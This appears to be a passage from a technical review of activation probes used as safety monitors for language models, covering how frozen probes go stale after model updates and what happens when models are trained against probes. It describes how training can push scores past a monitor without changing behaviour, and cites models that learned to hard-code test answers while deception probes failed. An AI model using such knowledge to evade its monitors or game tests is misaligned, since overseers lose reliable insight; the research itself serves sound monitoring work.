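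The training may have changed something, but these scores are very weak evidence of learning, and the author mentions noise as a possible explanation. An AUC of 0.528 would need about 850 independent examples per class to be two standard errors above chance. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used five conversations per question in one experiment and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Treating every conversation as a separate example could have made the results look more precise than they were.

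Choosing the best layer on the test data makes the problem worse. Suppose a model has 32 layers and none of their probes has any real ability. With a standard error of 0.041 and independent errors, the highest AUC would average about 0.58. The errors of real layers are correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their own older plots because its layers had been selected by test accuracy. Researchers can avoid the bias by fixing the layer in advance or choosing it on separate validation data. They can also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure many times, including the choice of layer, to see what scores chance alone produces.

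The "best" layer may be arbitrary even without noise. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found probes with perfect accuracy at two to four consecutive layers in a bracket-counting task. For one type of network, the selected layer was the third in some runs and the fourth in others. Removing the probe's direction at one of these layers eliminated 12% to 14% of the network's above-chance accuracy, but removing it at the other had no effect. Jiang resolves this by taking the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. Keeping the same layer throughout is simpler for comparisons between checkpoints.

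### Different features with the same accuracy

Even with plenty of test data, fresh probes at two checkpoints can be equally accurate while the first detects harmful intent and the second detects only alarming vocabulary, as in the earlier example.

Comparing the probes' predictions item by item is a quick first test. On a yes-or-no question, two probes with 90% accuracy can disagree on 0% to 20% of items, or about 18% if their errors are unrelated. Fitting two probes to different samples from the same checkpoint shows how much disagreement to expect from the fitting alone.

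Probes with nearly equal scores can make different errors. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe and their larger one differed by only 0.1 points, but the larger one was better at distinguishing adjectives from nouns in phrases, while the linear one was better at recognising singular proper nouns. The larger probe often mislabelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural.

To compare results item by item, researchers must save each prediction with an identifier. Ravulapalli and Chadha counted the trials in which Pythia-1.4B was wrong and gave the correct answer a low probability, but the probe was right. There were 64 of these trials early in pretraining and 147 at the end. Because the saved files have no trial identifiers, nobody can tell how many of the 64 were among the 147.

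High agreement isn't proof either, because intent and vocabulary may coincide on every test item. Cross-applying the probes helps a little. If the new probe also works on the old checkpoint's activations, the information it reads was probably already there, but if it fails, the cause may be drift. This check can also expose a bad refit, as it did in Jayabahu's secret-bit game.

The most demanding test is to hold out some content when fitting the probe, as Luo and colleagues did with deleted grammar rules. At each checkpoint, a safety team could fit a probe to requests about fraud and test it on requests about weapons. If the score on fraud stayed high while the score on weapons fell, the refitted probe would probably have switched to something specific to fraud. The test only works if the first probe generalises to weapons, and Wang and colleagues' results show that it may not.

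A refitted probe may also find a second copy of the same information. In Jiang's example, the activation h = (y, y) contains a label y twice, and a probe reads the first copy. If a change turns the activation into (0, y), the old probe fails, but a new one reads the second copy perfectly. The fresh score correctly shows that the label is still decodable, but not that the original copy survived.

### Information that the model doesn't use

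A probe can correctly read a property that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers remove the information the probe reads and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

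Removing features that ranked highly in both rankings changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The comparison favored the first group, because the researchers chose it partly for its effect on the answer. The difference was also smaller in five repeated runs (10.5% against 5.9%). Still, the experiment shows that a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its importance for the model.

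The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model doesn't use a property because removing the probe's direction has little effect. Jiang trained small networks on two tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Removing one direction reduced their performance by at most 4.9%. But probes refitted after the removal were as accurate as before, so the information was still there.

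Jiang then removed one direction after another, refitting the probe each time, until its accuracy fell to chance or 100 directions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, this reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The networks had been using the information, and refitting the probe once was enough to show that the original test couldn't have detected that use.

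A model's output scores can still reveal the correct answer when its final choice is wrong, as Ravulapalli and Chadha's counterexample, described earlier, shows. A probe that answers correctly when the model doesn't is therefore not enough to show that the output layer discarded the answer. The probe should be compared with another probe fitted to the output scores, not with the model's final choice.

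Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison on 193 wrong answers from the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. The difference in log loss was −0.007 (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162), so they found no sign that the hidden state held more information than the scores. This is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because the two probes were right on only 14% and 18% of these trials, close to the 17% expected from guessing among the six tasks in the prompt. The probes also had only 20 training examples for each possible answer.

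A monitor can work well with information that the model doesn't use, as long as that information reliably accompanies the behaviour of interest. But the information may not last, because nothing in training directly pushes the model to keep it. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, the representation of the deleted rules decayed once the training data no longer required them.

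## Benchmarks of safety probes after a model update

A company may compress, fine-tune or replace a model while the probe that monitors it stays frozen. Several studies from 2026 measured how well frozen safety probes work after such updates, and their results seem to conflict at first.

### Twelve updates to two models

Duan's benchmark covers two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and probes for four properties. One probe detects harmful requests and another detects personal information in a prompt. A third separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in prompts generated from templates. The fourth, called "refusal-compliance", separates requests that a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them. Each probe reads the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers. Duan fitted five versions of each probe to different subsamples of the training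 prompts.

Five of the 12 updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits so that the model takes fewer resources to run. The other seven used fine-tuning. Three were LoRA updates, one each for general instruction following, refusal and removing personal information. Three more were the same updates merged permanently into the weights. The last used QLoRA, which trains a LoRA update on top of a quantized model. Three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe version.

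| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Duan also fitted fresh probes to the updated model in 42 combinations, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Most of the decline was therefore drift without loss, although the median does not rule out a few cases where the information became harder to read.

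The percentages are less precise than they look. The 1,680 fine-tuning combinations come from only eight separately trained updates, because merging a LoRA update made almost no difference to the results. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats every combination as independent. The gap between fine-tuning and quantization is too large for this to matter, but smaller differences are less certain.

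The claim that QLoRA is especially damaging rests on a comparison that mixes the effect of the method with that of the training data. The only QLoRA update was trained for safety, while the LoRA figure averages over updates trained for three purposes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares the two methods using the same refusal examples for training. On Qwen2.5-7B, the old probes' AUC fell by 0.048 and 0.058 after two sizes of QLoRA update, and by 0.081 and 0.051 after LoRA. On Qwen2.5-3B, it fell by 0.093 and 0.098 after QLoRA, and by 0.097 and 0.080 after LoRA. These results give little reason to think that QLoRA is worse.

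Quantization can also be harmful. It changed the average AUC by less than half a point on the 7B model, but lowered it on the 3B model by 3.6 points with 4-bit weights and 2.3 points with 8-bit weights. Bakker and Louizos found that most of this loss came from one of the six layers.

### Fragile and stable properties

The type of probe mattered almost as much as the type of update. Duan's overall rates of big drops understate the risk after fine-tuning because they include quantization, which rarely did any harm. The last column below gives the rates for fine-tuning alone, calculated from the published totals. Each property has 420 fine-tuning combinations, and only 16 of all 768 big drops came from quantization. Where those 16 can't be assigned to a property from the totals, the column gives a range.

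| Property | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

Duan suggests that personal information may occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. Another possible explanation is that two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal information. This can be only a small part of the explanation, because even if every probe for personal information had failed after those two updates, at least three quarters of those probes must also have failed after the other five.

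The fixed cut-off of 0.05 exaggerates the contrast because AUC is compressed near 1. Under the Gaussian formula from the theory section, a refusal probe that starts at an AUC of 0.993 must lose about 35% of its class separation before its AUC falls by 0.05, while a personal information probe that starts at 0.848 must lose only 19%. The medians in the table correspond to losses of separation of about 31% for personal information, 12% for harmful requests, 12% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rough figures suggest that the personal information probe is unusually fragile and that the other three are fairly similar.

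The order also changes when a monitor may flag only 1% of negative examples. Under that limit, the median share of positive examples it catches fell by 12 percentage points for high stakes, 10 for harmful requests, 7 for personal information and 3 for refusal. The probe for personal information was the weakest to begin with, so its share probably had less room to fall.

All these probes read the prompt. In a small check with 12 combinations, Duan found that probes reading the model's response lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes reading the prompt. Monitors of a model's responses may therefore need checking even more often.

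### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict the change in AUC before measuring any probe on the updated model. The predictor's inputs included the property, the layer, the kind of update, the old probe's AUC and the distance between the two class averages. Duan compared the predictor with eight lookup rules, such as using the average change for the same update and layer. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, with one group at a time left out of the training data.

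| Left out of the training data | Best lookup rule | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The predictor beat the lookup rules by the required margin of 0.05 in every test except the last, where its training data came from a single model. Some of its advantage in the two tests with the largest margins may come from duplicates. Three LoRA updates have near-identical merged versions, and when one of a pair was held out, the other could stay in the training data. The predictor's inputs included the purpose of an update, so it could match the held-out update to its duplicate, whereas the lookup rules had to fall back on broader averages.

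The predictor could still help a team that has too many probes to check at once. When only 30% of the probes could be checked, following the predictor's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. Duan recommends using it to decide what to check first, not to replace checking. A team that has kept its labelled prompts can run them through the new model and measure the old probe directly, which takes little compute and is much more reliable than the predictor.

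### Old probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

Although small LoRA updates broke many of these probes, Tsatsos found that probes can survive much heavier training. For each of four base models, Tsatsos fitted a probe to detect unsafe requests and applied it unchanged to two successors: the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

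The probes used XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain alarming words. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt it hadn't been fitted to. The rotation in the table is the angle between the old and new "safety directions", which run from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one.

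| Base model | Probe on base | Distilled: old probe | Distilled: fresh probe | Rotation | Instruction-tuned: old probe | Instruction-tuned: fresh probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
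| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts written by other people, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The angle predicted these changes poorly, and the old probes kept more of the class separation in the distilled models than the cosine formula predicts. Tsatsos also split the prompts into two arbitrary groups in 35 ways, and the directions between those groups rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

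Even so, the old probes were slightly stale. A fresh probe scored higher in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, because unsafe requests had become easier to separate in the successors. A benchmark that only compares an old probe with its own earlier score, as Duan's main measure does, would miss this kind of staleness.

The averages can also hide failures on particular topics. With one fixed layer, the old Llama probe lost 0.125 AUC on the distilled model for prompts about historical events and 0.062 for prompts about privacy. Each topic has only 50 or 75 prompts, so these figures are noisy. The intervals around the averages are also too narrow because the tests share most of their training prompts. The agreement across four model families and two collections is better evidence than any single interval.

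Tsatsos dropped a third kind of successor, trained only by reinforcement learning, because those models had barely changed. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. However, in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, reinforcement learning lowered a frozen probe's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

### What a stable AUC leaves out

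A probe that mostly detects words can keep its AUC through an update and still be a poor monitor. The harmless prompts in both XSTest and OR-Bench were written to sound harmful. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier in Tsatsos's comparison had an AUC of 0.728, and the probes on the base models beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, it had an AUC of 0.640, and the probes beat it by between 0.03 (Llama) and 0.20 (the largest model). When ordinary instructions replaced OR-Bench's harmless prompts, every probe had an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998. A high AUC may therefore show only that the harmless prompts were easy to distinguish from the harmful ones.

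*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) shows why the text-only score matters after an update. Its frozen probes had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.942 after fine-tuning on a small number of examples had compromised the model's safety training. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt scored 0.813. At the low end, the frozen probes barely beat this classifier, even though 0.824 would pass Duan's test for a usable monitor.

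Thresholds carry over less well than AUC. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but changing the dataset while keeping the same base models meant that it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Changing the model caused a different failure. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

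Shire and Kim measured the second problem in their 18 main comparisons, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Nine comparisons mostly tested a probe from a base model on its instruction-tuned version, and in eight of them the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled. The other nine mostly covered updates to models that had already been instruction-tuned, and in that group the share at least doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one. None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria, which use only AUC.

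Safety probes seem to degrade most in the early steps of post-training. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning of the base model multiplied the false-alarm rate by 5.9, while each of the next two steps raised it by only about 5%. The prompt format also changed at the first step, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

A team can detect most of these failures without new labels by running its stored harmless prompts through the updated model. Shire and Kim estimated the change in the false-alarm rate as

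[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the new ones. They raised an alarm when this ratio was at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across all the layers they tested in the first group, the check caught 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. A rule based on changes in AUC caught 1.9%.

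### Why XSTest probes survive in some studies and fail in others

Duan's stable refusal probe and Tsatsos's probes both use XSTest. So do the probes that Bakker and Louizos found going stale after refusal training. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Duan, refusal probe | Bakker and Louizos | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Instruction-tuned, 2B and 7B | Instruction-tuned, 3B and 7B | Base, 7B to 32B |
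| Update | Quantization, LoRA, QLoRA | LoRA and QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples | Distillation or instruction tuning |
| Activation | Last token of chat-formatted prompt | Last prompt token | Average of last 8 tokens of raw text |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | The same six layers | Best layer, chosen on training prompts |
| Training prompts | About 270 | 315 | 375 or 400 |
| Test prompts | Same types as in training | Same types as in training | New types |
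| Change in AUC | Median −0.005 | Mean −0.048 to −0.098 after fine-tuning | −0.011 to +0.027 |

Differences in the measured property can't explain the disagreement, because all three studies use the same labels. Duan's name for the probe is a little misleading, since the labels describe whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. The benchmark's harmful-request probe measures something very similar on a different collection of prompts, yet it failed much more often. The contrast between "harmfulness" and "refusal" may therefore be due to the different datasets as much as to different concepts.

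Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's procedure closely, and both studies include Qwen2.5-7B, so token position, layers and sample size are unlikely to explain the difference between their results. Part of the difference probably comes from how they summarise the results. Duan's median covers all 12 updates, including the harmless ones, and is barely affected by how far the worst probes fell. In a smaller set of tests after fine-tuning, 9 of Duan's 54 refusal probes had become stale. If each had lost 0.2 of AUC, the mean would have fallen by 0.033 while the median hardly moved. That fall in the mean is a sizeable share of the smallest mean loss on the 7B model (0.048) but well short of the largest (0.081).

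The fine-tuning data could explain the rest. In Bakker and Louizos's updates, half the examples trained the model to answer unsafe requests with one of five stock refusals. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activation at the last prompt token, which is the same activation the probe reads, so this training acts directly on it. Duan's safety updates may have done so less strongly, but Duan doesn't give the size of the fine-tuning sets, and neither study varied the training data alone.

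The number of fine-tuning examples poorly predicts how much a probe is harmed. On the 7B model, LoRA fine-tuning on 256 examples (only 32 training steps, at eight examples per step) harmed the probe more than LoRA fine-tuning on 512 examples. Distillation on 800,000 examples did much less harm in Tsatsos's tests.

Token position is the most plausible reason for Tsatsos's better results. In raw text, the last eight tokens are mostly the user's own words. In a chat-formatted prompt, the last token comes just before the model's answer, and post-training changes what the model does there. Laubrock's results, described earlier, fit this explanation. Probes moved between model versions lost little performance at the tokens of a text and much more at the last token of the prompt. Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, and their AUCs hardly changed, even in chat-formatted prompts where they used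 only the user's message. None of the three XSTest studies compared the two positions after the same update. Scoring Bakker and Louizos's updated models at both positions would be a simple test.

The choice of layer is a less likely explanation. Tsatsos repeated the transfer at every layer with a simpler probe based on the difference between class averages, and the worst loss was 0.030. Sample size also looks unimportant here because all three studies used a few hundred prompts. It could still matter more generally, since a larger sample should make a probe less dependent on accidental details that an update can disturb. Shire and Kim fitted their stable probes to 3,200 prompts.

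The test prompts may have contributed too. A probe tested on familiar types of prompt can use details specific to those types, whereas Tsatsos's probes had to rely on features that generalised to new types. If fine-tuning disturbs the specific details more, probes with higher initial scores would also tend to drop more. Nobody has tested this, and Duan's refusal probe, which started at 0.993 and stayed stable, is some evidence against it.

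### When the model's beliefs change

A frozen probe can also score lower because training changed what the probe measures. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on invented documents to give them new beliefs, for example that a fictional AI company exists. Before the fine-tuning, they fitted truth probes to the original models using 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts.

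The frozen probes still worked well on statements of this kind. In Qwen3-14B, their average AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.98 when the statements stood alone, and from 0.97–0.98 to 0.87–0.90 in three chat formats. The test probably reused training statements, so it may make the probes look better than they are. The initial score of 1.000 matches the probes' score on their training statements, while their average on a subject left out of training was 0.947.

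Nutter and colleagues then used the same probes to separate real people, places and objects from fictional or made-up ones. The AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.649 in Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.843 to 0.819 in Llama-3.3-70B. The Qwen probe may have gone stale, but the model's answers had also changed. The average probability Qwen gave to made-up things being real rose from about 6% to about 60%. A truth probe is meant to read what the model treats as true, but the AUC was computed from labels of what is actually real. If Qwen now treats invented companies as real, the probe could be reading it accurately and still get a lower AUC.

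Results from later training support this interpretation. After the researchers fine-tuned the Qwen models on conversations meant to hide the models' new behaviours, the frozen probes' AUC rose to 0.907, above its original level, and the probability for made-up things fell to about 12%. Probes that no longer matched the representation would be unlikely to recover alongside the models' answers. Fresh probes fitted to labels for what really exists wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they could learn to separate real from invented names without measuring what the models believe.

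### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Researchers have asked the same question about sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without labels. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained one on the base version of Mistral-7B and applied it to the chat version. As Tsatsos recounts, they replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. The base autoencoder preserved 98.85%, almost as much as one trained on the chat model (99.01%). But the method worked poorly on the first version of Gemma 2B.

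Galichin and colleagues extended the comparison in 2026 to Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. Base autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse. The old features remained relevant in the chat models but became active in different patterns, which the researchers call feature drift. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to justify reusing a feature as a safety monitor, because a feature once associated with harmful requests may now respond to something else. Researchers can detect that change only by testing the feature on labelled prompts.

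## Experiments that train a network against a probe

Most of the training described so far did not involve the probes, which researchers applied later. A researcher can instead include a probe's score in the training objective, usually to improve the network's behaviour. The probe then goes stale in a different way. If the loss includes the score w · h + b, the score's gradient with respect to the activation h is w, so each step pushes the activation along the one direction the probe measures. A random change would lie almost entirely outside that direction. Training can therefore lower the score without changing the behaviour, so a falling score is weak evidence of better behaviour.

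Other methods use the probe only to grade texts or choose between them. No gradient passes through the probe, so the pressure on the activations is indirect.

### Classifiers trained together with the network

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders, small networks that turn a tweet into a vector, for simple tasks such as predicting whether the tweet mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained a second classifier to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the vector. They reversed the sign of this classifier's gradient before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder learned to make the classifier fail.

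This co-trained classifier ended up right about 50% of the time, which is chance level because the data were balanced. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets.

| Encoder's task | Attribute | New classifier, ordinary encoder | New classifier, encoder trained to hide the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
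| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training reduced the new classifier's above-chance accuracy by 16% to 59%, although the information appeared to be completely gone when measured with the co-trained classifier. The encoder changed at every step to counter the co-trained classifier, but it was frozen while the new one was trained. Larger co-trained classifiers, heavier penalties and groups of up to five classifiers helped in some settings, but none removed the information completely.

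*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a reply that Elazar co-wrote, questioned what the new classifiers had found. It repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the classifiers on other data. On tweets by authors absent from the training data, accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On hotel reviews, both were close to 50%. Classifiers for the ordinary encoders also failed on the reviews, where accuracy for age fell from 67.9% to 51.0%, so much of what they had learned was specific to one sample of tweets.

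This weakens the gender and age results, but the reply did not cover race, the easiest attribute to recover. Elazar and Goldberg's classifier had reached 59.7% for race on new tweets from the same collection. Failure on reviews also doesn't prove that the encoder discards an author's age when it processes reviews, since a classifier trained on reviews might have found it.

Complete removal is sometimes possible, but it can make the model's predictions worse. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested removal by fitting five independent probes to held-out data, and found that most well-known methods leave demographic information readable. On one Dutch dataset, the method that worked best lowered the probes' score from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance, but the AUC for the model's intended outcome also fell, from 0.90 to 0.71. When outcomes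 differ between groups, removing information about group membership also removes information about the outcome.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes as training signals

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares three ways of using probes as the only signal for improving a language model's behaviour. The harmfulness experiments use two models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its usual refusals, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse. The dishonesty experiments use Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

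At each step, the model answered 16 prompts, half of them from the harmful or dishonest class. With a single probe, the loss was

loss = average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β · KL

Here z(h) is the probe's score for one token of an answer, and a positive score means "harmful" or "dishonest". The first term is zero only if every token scores −1 or lower. KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Training adjusted a LoRA adapter for 50 steps, or 30 for dishonesty. What happened to the probe after each step depended on the regime:

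- A frozen probe kept its original weights.
- A continuously updated probe started from its current weights and trained further on the changed model's activations.
- A retrained probe started again from scratch.

The refits needed no new labels because they reused the texts from the first fit (750 harmful and 750 benign answers in the harmfulness experiments). The researchers also tried groups of 16 probes, in which the group flags a token if any one of its probes does.

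With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the answers' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updated probes reduced harmfulness much further and barely changed performance on general benchmarks. Retrained probes had similar effects. The MASK benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Qwen's MASK score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe and to 0.75 with 16.

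The harmfulness result is less impressive than the score suggests. At the checkpoints studied closely, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers. The models often reinterpreted a request, such as turning one about a bomb into a recipe. Many answers were garbled, especially Mistral's. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and Qwen's answers stayed coherent.

### Why the frozen probes failed

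To find the cause, the researchers tracked the frozen probe's average score on harmful and benign answers. Both averages fell until the harmful one crossed the probe's fixed boundary at zero, yet the two classes stayed separable. The loss helps explain this, because its gradient is w for any token scoring above −1 in either class. It therefore pushes both classes in the same direction without requiring them to overlap.

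This failure would barely change the AUC, as in the earlier examples of shifts. But once every answer scores below zero, the probe labels everything benign, and its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the information was gone.

Refitting prevents the loss from falling in this way, because the refitted probe can undo a common shift by changing its constant. The loss can then stay low only if the model's own answers resemble the labelled benign texts more than the harmful ones. This is probably why updated probes changed the behaviour. It may also explain the disrupted text, since the loss doesn't specify what a good answer looks like.

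The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from the original direction, but the representation itself didn't necessarily turn as far. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten probes to different samples of activations from one unchanged model. The average cosine between their directions was only 0.25, or about 76 degrees.

### What new probes could read afterwards

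After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the selected checkpoints. The table gives the highest AUC from any layer for harmfulness.

| Probe used in training | Regime | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe | Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe | Updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe | Retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 |
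| 16 non-linear probes | Frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes | Updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes | Retrained | 0.84 | 0.86 |

For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.99 before training with updated probes and 0.98 to 0.99 afterwards. The frozen probes had therefore failed even though the network hadn't lost much information, and refitting the probes during training hadn't removed the information either.

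With 250 test examples per class, each harmfulness figure has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so the changes of 0.01 could easily be sampling noise. The drops of 0.02 to 0.04 after training against 16 probes are more likely to be real because they appear in all six cases, although those cases share test examples.

Taking the best layer can also hide losses at other layers. In the retrained regime, harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers, which would be a problem for a monitor that used one of them. The labelled answers in this test also didn't come from the trained models. The result therefore shows that a model still distinguishes harmful from benign text that it reads, but not that a probe would catch the model's own harmful answers.

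The new probes may also rely partly on vocabulary. One model answered the request about a bomb with a harmless recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores in that recipe to the word "bomb". The researchers present this as evidence that the concept remains detectable, but a probe that only recognised alarming words would produce the same result.

### Separating the probe's effect from ordinary drift

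A probe can become less accurate during this kind of training even if the training objective isn't the cause, so the experiments need a comparison without a probe. Wehner and Fritz included one for toxicity in Gemma-3-1B. In preference training, a probe or an ordinary text classifier picked the least and most toxic of five answers, and the model learned to prefer the less toxic one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with or without a penalty equal to a frozen probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's answers were toxic.

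| Training | Toxic answers | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, other old probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
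| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The fine-tuning results resemble those for harmfulness. The probe used in the penalty became slightly less accurate, but a new probe detected toxicity as well as before. Wehner and Fritz think the original probe's scores fell but stayed in mostly the same order, so resetting its threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy.

The lowest AUCs came from the preference training that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by their probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. That may be right, but they ran each condition with a single seed. Also, if the AUCs come from the same 100 test prompts as the toxicity rates, only about 11 answers in the no-probe condition were toxic, and the standard error of the new probes' AUC of 0.770 is about 0.09. The new probes probably had few toxic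 examples to learn from as well, which would explain why they did worse than the old ones. The old probes could still decode toxicity, with an AUC of about 0.866.

Reinforcement learning can also cause large drops in probe AUC without a probe in the objective. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 review of this research, describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models learned to write expected test answers directly into their code. The AUC of general deception probes on this behaviour fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding a probe penalty to the reward didn't increase the drift.

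Refitting alone didn't solve the problem, because some of the general probes that failed had been fitted after the training. A new probe fitted to examples from the coding task reached 1.00. The trained models had also become more likely to call the practice acceptable (45% to 65% of responses, up from 10% to 40%), so they may no longer have represented it as deception. As with the invented beliefs described earlier, a lower score can reflect a change in what the probe measures.

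Researchers can keep drift out of the training signal by freezing the network that the probe reads. According to the same review, Prasad and colleagues ran each answer through an unchanged copy of the original model and applied their hallucination probes there, so only the text could affect the score. After training, the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations.

### Erasing memorised text

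In the experiments on behaviour, any loss of information was a side effect of changing what the model does. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tried to remove the information itself. They trained a probe to distinguish texts that a model had memorised, such as software licences, from paraphrases that it hadn't. They fitted the probe to all but one of the memorised texts and tested it on the one left out, so it couldn't succeed by recognising particular words from its training examples.

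Changing a model's output didn't remove this signal. One method edited the weights that store the associations in a small transformer that had memorised nine texts. The lowest probability of reciting a text fell from 0.98 to less than 0.0001, but a new probe still had an accuracy of 1.000. The researchers also trained the model to imitate another network that had never memorised the texts. The model stopped reciting them, but a new probe scored 0.922 on it and at most 0.661 on the network it imitated, so most of the signal came from the earlier memorisation.

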